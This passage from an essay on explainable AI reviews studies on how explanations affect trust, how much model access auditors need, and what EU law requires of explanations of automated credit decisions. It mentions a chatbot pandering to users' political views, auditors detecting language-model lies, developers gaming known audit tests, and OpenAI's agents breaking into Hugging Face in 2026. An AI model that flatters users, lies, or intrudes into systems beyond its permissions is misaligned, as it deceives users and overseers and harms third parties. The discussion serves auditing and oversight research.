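Later studies suggest that people often trust a system more simply because it comes with an explanation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), visual explanations, rules and ordinary language all raised trust among 213 participants, with no significant difference between them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-written explanations to charts moderately raised perceived understanding and trust among 128 people, by 0.47 and 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes, respectively.

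More trust is harmful if the system is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even incorrect ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that, for people who could not readily answer a question themselves, a summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful kind of explanation tested.

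A good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust in it, and there is evidence that it can. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five tools, including LIME, SHAP and Anchors, on non-experts. The better they understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed the bias. Redesigning the charts to make the model easier to understand also reduced trust, so the relationship was causal.

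There is little evidence that people trust an explanation more because it is additively complete. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) reports that participants in two healthcare experiments trusted SHAP charts less than Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 removes one feature at a time and has no completeness guarantee; on the flagged app, it would give ten zeros. However, SHAP has the highest average rating printed for the second experiment (6.73 against 6.03 and 5.66), which contradicts the paper's description.

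People also draw conclusions that an explanation does not contain. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each covers what the other leaves open. A sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation would make such a pair.

### How much access auditors need

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. A finite number of queries cannot rule out failures on untested inputs, and the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying. A company that knows the tests can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries also do not show which part of a system is responsible for an answer. If a filter sits between a model and its users, for example, an auditor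 cannot study either one separately.

Casper and colleagues consider how an auditor could check whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't pander. Access to the model's activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to detect from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so cannot act on it. Failing to train such a classifier is stronger evidence than a set of harmless conversations, though a more powerful classifier might succeed.

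In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum and give several reasons to value it. The same test works on any kind of model and still works after the developer changes the training process. Black-box testing costs less than inspecting the internals and does not expose proprietary algorithms or data. Auditors can test a system before release, on situations that have not yet arisen, and can attribute the results to the system itself. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries are not always enough, because they cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

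Often there is no choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of leading AI systems as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. After an incident, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an external regulator typically has only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour to work with, unless the company cooperates. Even queries may be unavailable. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the only outside investigators could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

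Goyal and colleagues also measured how much access to a model helps an auditor. They trained neural networks as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how many of the audited model's layers it could read. In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Reading the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough. Because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs, the auditor mostly needs access to those outputs.

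The second task was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With predictions alone, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, access to the model's raw scores improved detection by 0.08 on average, and access to all its hidden layers improved it by about another 0.11. This matters for explanations because every black-box method relies on genuine answers.

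A third task, detecting lies by language models, shows a limit of white-box evidence. With full access and the most data, the auditor scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds.

Trade secrets need not prevent deeper access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely, through software that returns the results without releasing the model's parameters. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

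### The procedure "actually applied"

European law has begun to specify what an explanation must describe. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

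The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A printout of a neural network would therefore fail, even though its descriptive completeness is perfect. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she was shown, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain how it reached the real result.

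The judgment does not mention surrogates, but the words "actually applied" pose a problem for them, because a surrogate is a different procedure from the original. If the two disagree about a particular person, the surrogate explains a different decision from the one that was made. Even if they agree about that person, the surrogate may be wrong about what would have changed the outcome. This matters because the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

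Suppose a lender applies the toy detector's rule to loans, refusing anyone with either of two unpaid debts, and an applicant has both. KernelSHAP's surrogate gives 0.5 to each debt and predicts that repaying one would halve the score. Three queries to the real model show that repaying either debt alone changes nothing, but repaying both leads to approval. A lender can still use a surrogate to find changes worth reporting, as long as it checks each one on the model that made the decision.

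IG's attributions would mislead the applicant in the same way if the lender presented them as advice, even though they are computed from the real model and add up to the correct total. A white-box method therefore does not ensure a good legal explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further and argues that numerical weights are useless to a borrower, who needs a justification based on the facts and the relevant legal and contractual rules.

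The EU's AI Act separately requires that people be given "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role of certain high-risk systems in decisions about them. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rated ten methods on properties relevant to the Act's explanation duties. On a five-point scale, SHAP got 5 for including only features that matter, but 3 for completeness, defined as covering the model's full rationale. LIME got 2 for both. The ratings are expert judgements based on the literature, and Sovrano and colleagues say the ratings do not prove legal compliance.

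A true explanation can still be selective. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, warn that a company can choose the hypothetical changes that show its decisions in the best light, and that outsiders without access to the model would find this hard to detect. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant with two debts that repaying the first would not change the decision, and leave out that repaying both would. Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that would inspect the model directly and produce standard explanations for consumers.

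The Court's treatment of trade secrets supports a similar conclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved. If the authority received the model's parameters this way, it could run a verifier on them and give the applicant a proved reason for the refusal without disclosing the model.
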